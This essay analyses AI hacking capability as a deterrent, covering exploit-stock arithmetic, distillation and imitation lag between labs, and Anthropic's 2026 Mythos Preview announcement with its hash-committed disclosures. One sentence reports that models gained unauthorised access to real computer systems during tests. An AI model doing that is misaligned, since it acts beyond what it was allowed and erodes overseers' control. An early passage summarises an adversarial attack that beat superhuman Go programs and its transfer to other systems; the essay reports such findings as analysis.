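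However, someone who can't practise against a system may be able to practise against a similar one. The ring attacker, used unchanged against two other superhuman Go programs, won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. People transferred the trick much more successfully. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat Leela Zero, and other people have used the trick against further programs. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could learn a weakness from an open system and use it on a closed one. If the drone's pilot is an adapted version of a public model,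 the neighbour can start practising before any demonstration.

A rival may also capture the system. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, considers AI agents that break into networks and operate there on their own. A defender who catches one could question it on an isolated computer and learn how it responds to different defences. This might reveal how its owner's other agents would behave, whereas an ordinary captured exploit reveals one way in. Lohn adds that the information would be of little use if the owner could quickly update the other agents, which he expects would usually be possible.

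The Go results are only a rough guide to war. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they attacked versions of KataGo that stayed fixed while the attacker trained, whereas a military would keep changing its system. But Go should have been easier to defend than a fighter drone, because an attacker in Go can only place a stone or pass, while a drone also has to deal with weather, decoys and jamming.

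### An arsenal that refills itself

The flaw the official's government found overnight would worry the ministry most if that government could keep finding more. The ministry's engineers might patch every flaw he showed them and still be no safer if the model finds new flaws faster than the old ones disappear.

A simple calculation shows when that is true. Let d be the number of new exploits a state makes each month, and L their average lifetime in months. If the state has S usable exploits, it gains d a month and loses about S/L. The stock stops changing when the two are equal, which gives

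S = d × L.

If each exploit in the stock has a 5 percent chance of working against a given target, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^S, where S is the number of exploits in the stock. All the inputs in the table are invented.

| Arsenal | New exploits a month | Average life | Usable stock | Time to replace one | Chance that one works against a given target |
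|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 0.5 | 24 months | 12 | 2 months | 46% |
| AI-supplied | 20 | 3 months | 60 | 1.5 days | 95% |
| AI-supplied, with equal tools for defenders | 5 | 1 month | 5 | 6 days | 23% |

In the middle row, exploits stop working sooner because more people are searching for flaws, but the state finds new exploits so quickly that it still has five times as many as before. In the last row, defenders use equally good models to check their own software. They remove many flaws before the state reaches them, so it finds fewer, and they fix the rest sooner. The state then has fewer exploits than it had before AI, although it still finds them ten times as fast.

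The hand-built row may understate the stock that human analysts could maintain, because it assumes that an exploit lasts 24 months. Ablon and Bogart estimated a much longer average of 6.9 years for secret exploits. With a 6.9-year lifetime, half an exploit a month would support a stock of about 41, and AI would have to do considerably more to improve on it.

Burning one exploit costs the AI-supplied state in the middle row almost nothing, since it has 59 left and replaces the other in a day and a half. But the official has also revealed the ability that produces them, and that may cost far more. If he alarms the neighbour into adopting equal tools, his government moves from the middle row towards the last. Suppose the neighbour could do this at once. The stock after t months would be

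S(t) = 5 + 55e^(−t),

which is about 25 after one month and 8 after three. The chance of having an exploit that works against a given target would fall from 95 percent to 72 percent and then to about a third. The demonstration would have cost dozens of exploits that the official never showed anyone.

In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, says that showing off a model like Claude Mythos Preview has some value because it raises the standing of the country that has it. But he thinks a government that wanted to use the model to attack others would keep it quiet, so that people didn't go looking for the flaws it could exploit. If people were going to look anyway, because companies were selling similar models, revealing the model would only make the attacker lose those flaws sooner.

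Equal tools also help some defenders less than others. Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, point to abandoned software and to infrastructure that operators can rarely shut down for an update. A flaw there could still go unfixed for 24 months. A state that found five such flaws a month would build a stock of 120, even if the defenders had the same model and knew about every flaw.

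Lohn also argues that if attackers can make an exploit when they need it, they have less reason to keep a store, and the short life of each exploit matters less to them. The middle row gives some reason for caution. Twenty exploits a month, each with a 5 percent chance of suiting a given target, yield an average of one suitable exploit a month. That is faster than the 40 months a hand-built programme would take, but slow for a crisis that lasts two weeks.

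A new exploit is also only one part of an attack. Lohn notes that attackers need accounts and identities to operate from, and that these can take a long time to set up if they have to look legitimate, for instance by having real followers. Companies that provide internet services can slow this further by checking who their customers are. If a defender exposes an operation whose false identities took six weeks to build, the attacker will need about six weeks to recover, however quickly its model finds another flaw. Defenders may therefore do better to target these slower parts of an attack than to try to fix flaws as fast as an opponent's AI finds them.

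### A threat the target can test for itself

A common rule of cyber conflict is that advantage comes from using capabilities rather than possessing them, but Lohn calls this "somewhat overstated". Governments and companies already take account of foreign hacking teams without knowing which exploits they have. They assume a good enough team can get into any system with enough time and effort, and estimate how many such teams each country has.

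AI could make these estimates more precise. Organisations often hire specialists to test their systems by breaking into them, but few people can imitate the best foreign hackers, so few organisations get a realistic test. If attackers rely on AI models, a defender with the same model or a similar one can run the attack on itself. Suppose the ministry tries this and the model gets into the waterworks in seven attempts out of ten. The ministry now has good reason to believe that a government with such a model could stop its pumps. This raises q, the target's belief that the sender has a working weapon, to about 0.7 without the sender revealing any exploit.

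The test also helps the ministry defend itself by showing how the model got in. After a month of repairs, the model might succeed in only two attempts out of ten. The threat has become more believable and then much weaker, and the sender controlled neither change. The sender gains from such tests mainly where the target can see the problem but can't fix it soon, as with equipment that nobody maintains any more.

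Lohn cautions that the real attacker may have data, tools or expertise that the defender's copy lacks, or may lack something the copy has. If developers restrict access to the best models, the defender may have to test itself with a weaker one and underestimate the danger. If a test gives no clear answer, he thinks advantage may still come from using a capability, even if AI has advanced a great deal. He describes all his assessments as preliminary, and they rest more on reasoning about AI's likely effects than on observed cases.

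Lohn also considers what would happen if AI made attackers so strong that warning no longer helped the defender. Attackers could then announce their targets without needing surprise, and the defender would believe them. The defender could only respond by disconnecting whatever was threatened, which might give the attackers what they wanted. If the ministry took its pumping stations off the internet for good and sent engineers to turn every valve by hand, the official's government would have disrupted the water supply without attacking it. Lohn thinks it is far from clear that AI will give attackers such an advantage.

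## How soon can a rival copy an AI capability that has been shown?

A rival that can't disable an AI capability can try to build the same one. Suppose that five months after the official's second visit, the neighbour's engineers finish a model that finds software flaws as well as the official's does. The official's government can still run its model on any program. But the neighbour can now check its own waterworks first, and look for flaws in the official's country too. The five months are the imitation lag, the time between one developer showing an AI capability and another matching it.

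### What each kind of disclosure gives away

How soon a rival catches up depends partly on how much the first developer reveals.

| What the developer reveals | What a rival gains | What the rival still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| That the thing is possible | A reason to spend money on it | Work out how |
| Test results | A target, and a hint of which tasks the method suits | Find a method that reaches it |
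| The method | A recipe | Gather data and train a model |
| Access to query the model | Answers to any questions it likes | Train a model on the answers |
| The weights | The model itself | Find computers to run it |

Simply knowing that something is possible can speed up a rival. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes once Roger Bannister had. Its example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, fairly close to AlphaFold 2's 90. The team knew the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design, but DeepMind didn't publish the details until the day RoseTTAFold came out.

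A rival with the full recipe would still need time to train its own model. Epoch AI points out that a new training run might take three months, during which the leader moves further ahead. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend much more of their computing power on experiments than on final training runs. They wouldn't need to do this if they could copy what works.

Someone who obtains the weights can skip all of this. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that anyone can remove the safeguards from such a model and that its developer can never withdraw it. A thief who took the weights of a closed model would be in much the same position. A demonstration may show thieves which company to target, though it doesn't give them the weights. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker,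 Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry and government ranked ways of making AI more secure. Their top choice was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets.

### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original technique, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible output. Outside customers usually see only the finished text, but people now use the term for training on that text too.

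Letting a rival query a model reveals more than publishing a test result, because a result sums up thousands of answers in one number. If the official announces that his model finds 76 out of 100 flaws hidden in test programs, the neighbour learns only what score to aim for. But if the neighbour can buy access to the model, it can submit a million of its own programs and keep the explanation of every flaw the model finds. It can also concentrate on the kinds of program its own model handles badly.

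DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has shown how well this can work by distilling its R1 model into smaller ones. According to Epoch AI, it used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 percent. A student model that uses 32 billion parameters at a time, slightly fewer than R1's 37 billion, scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning because it owned the model, but an outsider may not be able to see all of a rival model's reasoning.

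Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that these could have yielded 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1. A developer can count the exchanges on accounts that it attributes to a rival, but outsiders can't easily check the attribution. The count also doesn't show how much the rival's model improved. Some researchers look for words that one model uses unusually often in other models' writing. That evidence is weak too, since people have also suggested that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

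In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to train Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anthropic had released Fable only about five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared. That might be long enough to collect Fable's answers and use them in the last stage of training, but hardly long enough to train a large model from the start. Tom's Hardware reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that several leading Chinese developers dispute that their progress comes from distillation.

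Epoch AI guesses that even successful distillation cuts the computing power a developer needs only severalfold, which is less than the tenfold gap between many Chinese companies and the leaders. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but less well elsewhere. To reason well in many settings, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error, which a developer can't get from a rival's answers alone.

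### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent "reasoning model", on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works in a similar way. Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

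DeepSeek took four months to produce R1, the same kind of model as OpenAI's o1-preview, though not as good. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, ran both models on a set of tests from the period and found R1 about 12 points behind, on a scale where the best model of the period scores 100. DeepSeek closed that gap with an improved R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview, but OpenAI and Google had released stronger models by then.

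Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing used for o1, though Epoch calls the figure for o1 speculative and thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are exaggerated.

It is harder to say how much DeepSeek learned from o1. According to Cloutier and colleagues, by mid-2024 every major developer was publishing research on letting models use more computation for each answer. OpenAI's release showed how well the idea could work, but rivals may have been only months from discovering that themselves.

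Release dates can also overstate how long a rival took to copy a capability. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method behind o1 within about two weeks of its announcement. Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until February 2025, so anyone judging by releases would have measured a lag of over five months.

### Measured lags

Most measurements compare open-weight models, many of them Chinese, with the best closed models, most of them American. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the average lag since January at four months. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day, it took the best open model so far and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

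The phrase "not significantly better" makes this a lenient test. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of simulations that allow for errors in the scores. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the average lag is six months. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score by 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the stricter test.

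The real lag may be longer than either figure. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and that leading companies keep some of their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate. Doubling a four-month lag gives eight months, the same lag that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

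The main estimate for hacking alone comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI based this on two kinds of test of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June. On 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from February. In longer simulated attacks on networks, it did about as well as a closed model from the previous November.

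That range slightly understates the lag of the other Chinese model AISI tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but in a simulated attack it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been among the best at hacking even then. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated both. It warns that the results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

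Newer figures conflict on whether the gap is closing. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) applies a hacking version of Epoch's index to GLM-5.3, which is newer than the models AISI tested. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares general test scores and finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind on 3 December.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it measured | Lag |
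|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May | General ability, best open models | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | May | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | by November | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | General scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 months |

How far a rival trails in AI overall is a poor guide to how far it trails in a particular skill. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key tests. But those tests didn't measure dangerous hacking, and Kimi K3 did far worse than the American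 models on one that did.

Forecasts based on a general lag have the same weakness. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, assumed a lag of seven months and predicted that adversaries could match Claude Opus 4.6 by September 2026. GLM-5.2 matched it in June on AISI's short tasks, but not in AISI's simulated attacks.

A four-month lag is the time a rival needs to match what the leader can do today, not to catch up, because the leader will have moved on by then. If the lag stays constant, the leader loses exclusive use of each capability after four months but always has newer ones. A closer competitor may end that exclusive use sooner. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average since late 2025.

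### How much of the loss comes from showing it

A company's lead in AI shrinks even if it stays secret, because rivals are working on the same problems. If a lead would have lasted six months in secret but lasts four after a demonstration, the demonstration shortened it by only two months.

Let a be the number of months a rival would need to match a capability on its own, counted from when the first developer has it. Let m be the number of months the developer waits before showing it, and k the number of months the rival needs to copy what it has seen. The rival catches up after a months or after m + k months, whichever is sooner, so the demonstration shortens the lead by

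a − m − k months,

or by nothing if that number is negative. (This treats k as fixed, although a rival that is already halfway there would probably copy faster.)

If a is 6 and k is 4, showing the capability immediately shortens the lead by two months, and waiting a month reduces the loss to one. After two months, a demonstration no longer shortens the lead, because the rival would have the capability just as soon without it. The kind of disclosure affects k. Publishing the weights makes k close to zero, so doing so immediately gives up nearly all six months. A bare announcement might leave k above 6 and not shorten the lead at all.

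The measured lag between a capability's release and a rival matching it doesn't show whether the release helped the rival. The lag is the time the rival took to copy the capability or the time it still needed to develop it independently, whichever was shorter. For example, a four-month lag could arise in two ways if the rival was six months behind when the developer first had the capability. The developer may have released it immediately and lost two months of its lead when the rival copied it. Or it may have waited two months to release it and lost nothing, because the rival still took the full six months to develop its own version.

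They also leave out any time the developer kept the model secret. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, according to Cloutier and colleagues, so OpenAI's lead began about seven months before the release.

Anthropic probably lost little of its lead over OpenAI, its nearest rival, by revealing a jump in hacking ability in April. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. OpenAI can't have trained a model like that in sixteen days, so it must have been well into developing GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement. Secrecy might still have extended Anthropic's lead over Chinese companies, which were further behind.

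Moonshot's Kimi K3 offers the closest thing to evidence about copying through query access. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes a test of how far models could get towards a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent. The American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit in about 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot could copy Claude's general skills but not its hacking skills, because Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks and so leave no answers to train on. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with such filters switched off.

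If that is right, a company can show what a model can do and still protect much of its lead by not letting customers use the ability. But nobody has tested this explanation. Moonshot may have put less work into hacking than into the skills that popular tests measure. GLM-5.2 is a partial counterexample, because its lag on AISI's hacking tests was about the same as the general lag for open models.

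American companies' efforts to make distillation harder may provide a second piece of evidence. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had strengthened its defences and that companies were hiding more of their models' reasoning. It estimated that the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to as much as nine. But the US government was also making it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips, so researchers couldn't tell from a longer lag which measure had caused it. To isolate the effect of disclosure, they would need to compare similar capabilities that developers had shown and hidden, but companies rarely publish when they first had a capability.

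### A copied model and a patched exploit

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capability is worth 10 units a month while only one state has it and 4 a month once a rival has it too. If the state keeps the capability secret and its lead lasts six months, the capability is worth 6 × 10 + 6 × 4 = 84 units over a year. If a demonstration shortens the lead to four months, it is worth 4 × 10 + 8 × 4 = 72, a seventh less. An exploit worth 10 units a month would be worth 120 over the same year if it stayed secret and kept working, but only 5 if its owner showed it to a ministry that repaired the flaw in two weeks.

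The comparison depends heavily on how much value a capability keeps once a rival has it too. A model that translates intercepted messages stays nearly as useful to a spy agency after its rival builds one, but a model that finds flaws loses more of its value because the rival can repair them first. If the capability lost all its value once the rival had it, the two lost months would remove 20 of the 60 units, or a third.

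A rival also tends to catch up in stages. Kimi K3 could already do part of what the best American models could, and its successors may do more. An exploit loses its value gradually only across a whole economy, not on a single machine. The owner of a leading model has some warning that its lead is shrinking, and can use the remaining months to train a better one. If someone publishes or steals the weights, the owner gets no such warning, because a rival with enough computers could be running the same model within days.

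## What happened when AI hacking ability was shown in public in 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. This was a safety announcement rather than a deterrent threat. Anthropic made no demands, and it wanted software makers to repair the flaws, whereas a state threatening to use an exploit would most want to prevent repairs. But Anthropic faced the same difficulty as the official with the laptop, because the most convincing evidence of the model's ability would also have shown strangers how to break into computers.

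### Evidence that gave little away

Anthropic's best-known figure comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested the model on a set of flaws in Firefox 147. Mozilla had patched all of them in the next version. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which limits what an intruder can do after getting in, so these exploits could not have taken over an ordinary user's computer by themselves. The result is good evidence of a large jump between the two models, but weaker evidence of what Mythos Preview could do to a well-defended target.

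In a second test, Carlini and colleagues ran their models on current software from about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure each model could cause, from a simple crash (level 1) to complete control of the program (level 5). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

They also described a few previously unknown flaws in detail, after the makers had patched them. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let anyone crash a machine remotely. The model found it in a series of about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. After several thousand scans of Linux, the model had also found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not turn any of them into a working exploit. The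 only Linux exploits it got to work were for attackers who already had an account on the machine.

Anthropic said it had found thousands more serious flaws, but it withheld the details because over 99 percent of them were still unpatched. The count was partly an extrapolation. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them, and Anthropic assumed that the reports they had not reviewed would be similar.

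| What Anthropic offered in April | What an outsider could check then | New flaws it gave away |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on old Firefox flaws | How the test worked | None |
| A few named flaws | The flaw and its patch | Those few, already patched |
| 15 sealed documents | That the documents existed | None |
| Thousands of other flaws | Nothing | None |

A state could copy most of this. The official could show the ministry how well his model exploits last year's flaws without losing any of this year's. The ministry would learn that the model is skilled, but not whether it can get into the pumping stations.

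### How to seal a secret

The 15 sealed documents were hash commitments. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, a kind of fingerprint. Carlini and colleagues used a standard one, SHA-3-224, whose fingerprints are always 56 characters long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work out a file from its fingerprint.

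Suppose an analyst has found the flaw in Halden's pumping program and wants to be able to prove it later.

1. She writes a full report of the flaw and keeps it secret.
2. She runs the report through the hash function and publishes the 56 characters.
3. She sends the report privately to Halden, which issues a patch.
4. She publishes the report. Anyone can run it through the same function and compare the result with the characters she published at step 2.

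If the two match, the report existed, word for word, on the day she published the fingerprint. She can't have written it afterwards, because she would have had to find a new file with the old fingerprint, and there are 2^224 possible fingerprints. She might have tried to cheat in advance by preparing two different reports with the same fingerprint, then revealing whichever suited her. That is easier, but would still take about 2^112 attempts, or roughly 160 trillion years at a trillion attempts a second.

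Until step 4, though, an outsider knows almost nothing about the content. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that their sealed files "could be empty". An outsider can rule out a literally empty file, because its SHA-3-224 fingerprint always begins with 6b4e and none of the 15 fingerprints does. But an outsider couldn't tell the fingerprint of a page of nonsense from that of a report of a devastating flaw. Opening the file lets other people test its contents, but doesn't prove them correct.

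The analyst could also cheat by sealing a hundred guesses and opening only the correct ones. A promise to open every document by a fixed date guards against this, because outsiders can count any that stay shut. Anthropic promised to open each of its 15 documents within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

A hash commitment therefore does little for someone who wants to threaten with a particular exploit. While the document is sealed, the ministry has no more reason than before to believe the exploit is real, and once it is opened, Halden can repair the flaw. But a series of opened commitments can build a reputation. Suppose the ministry thinks the official is equally likely to be honest, with all his sealed reports genuine, or a bluffer, with half of them worthless. It would give his first report a 75 percent chance of being genuine. If he opens five and all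 are genuine, it should give the sixth, still sealed, a 98 percent chance, because a bluffer would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting through five. This works only if he can't choose which reports to open.

### What Anthropic has opened

On 17 July, 101 days after the announcement, all 15 documents were still sealed. This did not necessarily break the promise, because the 135 days ran until 20 August for a flaw that Anthropic reported on 7 April, and until later for flaws it reported later. But one of the documents concerned a flaw that had become public on the morning of the announcement, so secrecy could hardly have been the reason for keeping that document sealed.

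Anthropic has opened many other commitments. In May it started a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November, according to its disclosure dashboard. Some of the flaws the dashboard now describes sound like those whose details Anthropic withheld in April. For example, the April post mentions a way round the certificate checks in a cryptography library, and the dashboard lists more than one flaw of that kind. But the ledger uses a longer fingerprint, SHA-3-512, of a file in a different format, so opening a ledger entry doesn't open an April commitment, even if both concern the same flaw. To keep its original promise, Anthropic has to publish the original files.

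The ledger guards well against selective opening. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company never removes a fingerprint and marks the findings it withdraws. In September Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries out of 2,736, more than makers had fixed. Not all of these were mistakes, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the report, which changes the fingerprint. But outsiders can see the number and ask about it. The dates are harder for them to check, because the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the fingerprint first appeared. Only the day of publication is proof of timing, and by September Anthropic had updated the ledger just twice, each time in bulk.

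An opened report contains a second fingerprint, of the program that demonstrates the flaw, so Anthropic can publish the report and let everyone check it without releasing the program.

The deadline is the weakest part of the scheme. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found ten entries that had passed 90 days in June and were still sealed, with another 168 due within a month. He also found that Anthropic promises in its policy to release details after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is sooner, but elsewhere says it will generally wait 45 days after a patch. The policy also allows 14-day extensions, and Anthropic can change the deadline in extenuating circumstances. These exceptions protect users whose software is still vulnerable, but they also make it harder to tell whether a company is withholding details out of caution or because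 it has nothing to show.

### Taking the company's word

Bruce Schneier, who writes on computer security, objected in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that outsiders were being asked to trust Anthropic, which had given access to the model only to the 50 or so organisations it chose for Project Glasswing. He also thought the model would probably do less well on unusual software than on the popular programs it had been tested on. That matters for threats against infrastructure, because a pumping station is more likely than a laptop to run obscure software.

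The public record was inconclusive at the time. A week after the announcement, VulnCheck searched the public catalogue of software flaws and found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers, but only one that explicitly credited Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's decision not to release its best model was weak evidence of the model's hacking ability, even though it meant giving up sales. A company bluffing about an ordinary model would lose little by withholding it. Saying that a product is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity for the company's other products. Tests designed by other people were a better reply to Schneier.

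In April, the UK's AISI ran Mythos Preview ten times on a simulated network attack, and it completed the attack three times. In May, a newer version completed it six times and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it three times. These tests are better evidence about real attacks than the Firefox figures, because a model has to carry out a whole series of steps instead of writing one exploit. But ten runs are too few to compare the models reliably. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45 percent chance of success on each run, they would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The results show that Mythos Preview could complete this sort of attack, but they don't establish that it improved between April and May, or that GPT-5.5 was exactly as good as the April version.

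University researchers also built two harder tests, described in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives a model 41 old flaws in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of exploit on 21 of them. No other model did so under the same conditions, though one succeeded on two flaws when run with special software around it. ExploitGym uses 898 old flaws in a wider range of programs and gives the model two hours for each. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 on 15.

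Anthropic ran the trials of its own models in both cases, so the tests were not fully independent. For ExploitBench, however, the researchers checked the results and full transcripts afterwards, and a computer did the scoring without any human or AI judge. These safeguards would make it difficult for a company to fake 21 successes.

Some critics accept that the model is capable but think Anthropic chose its examples badly. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* concerns a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used as a showcase. The security company AISLE gave the flaw to eight open-weight models, and all of them detected it. Another firm exploited it with Opus 4.6 three days after the patch. These are fair points about that one flaw, but recognising a flaw is much easier when someone has already picked out the right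 code, and Mythos Preview had searched hundreds of files. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge the Opus 4.6 exploit but say it needed human guidance, whereas theirs did not.

The claim about thousands of serious flaws has held up less well than the claim about skill. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, of which three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was real. Outside firms have reviewed thousands of reports and confirmed most of them, so these five are too few to outweigh that record. But in November Anthropic lowered three of its published totals because many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of one another.

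By then OpenAI had made a comparable claim. In September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a model could reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The label doesn't reveal any flaw that a rival could patch. It is slightly more convincing than a boast, because OpenAI's rules attach restrictions to it that the company would presumably prefer to avoid. But OpenAI wrote the definition and graded the model itself.

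Other evidence was produced unintentionally. For example, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

### What the announcement cost

A revealed capability can lose individual flaws, its exclusivity, or its ability to produce more. Mythos Preview's announcement had a different effect on each.

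The announcement directly caused hardly any flaws to be patched. The flaws it named already had patches, and nobody can repair a flaw from its fingerprint. Software makers have since patched several hundred others because Anthropic sent them reports. A state that made the same announcement but kept the reports to itself would have lost the use of only those flaws that other people found because the news made them look harder. That number may be large, since organisations disclosed a record number of serious flaws in June, but Anthropic's reports and other companies' models also contributed to the record. Nobody has separated the effect of the news from the effect of the tools.

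Anthropic was soon no longer the only company with a model this capable, though its announcement was probably not the main reason. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April, and it did as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated attack. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it had argued that such abilities would soon spread anyway. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as good as Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months.

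Anthropic also deliberately gave up some of its exclusive access. It promised the Glasswing partners up to $100 million worth of model use. In October it let qualifying security professionals apply to use its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer restrictions on hacking. A state with a secret weapon would not do this, so how fast Anthropic's lead shrank is a poor guide to how fast a state's would.

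The ability itself still worked after it was revealed. In late July, sixteen weeks after the announcement, Anthropic published a weakness that Mythos Preview had found in HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May NIST advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round of a competition for signatures meant to resist future quantum computers. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that HAWK would be much easier to break if someone found a certain extra symmetry in its mathematics, but at the time they knew of no way to use this against it. According to Anthropic, the model found that symmetry.

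Anthropic also published an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. The full cipher uses more rounds of scrambling, so this attack doesn't break it. Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026) notes that the model behind both results had not yet been released.

The HAWK result illustrates the difference between a capability and its products. The weakness was a use-and-lose discovery, because NIST can reject or change HAWK before anyone depends on it, but the model that found it was no less capable for being well known. This is only one example, and it comes from mathematics, where no defender had spent the intervening months preparing. To find out whether publicity had made Mythos Preview less useful for hacking, researchers would need to run it on the same programs every month and see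 whether it found fewer flaws. Anthropic's running total has continued to grow, but it combines many models and programs, so researchers can't use it to tell.

### How governments responded

The responses that clearly concern Mythos Preview came from Britain and the United States, which already had good relations with Anthropic or authority over it. Britain's AISI tested the model, as described above. Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials before it announced them.

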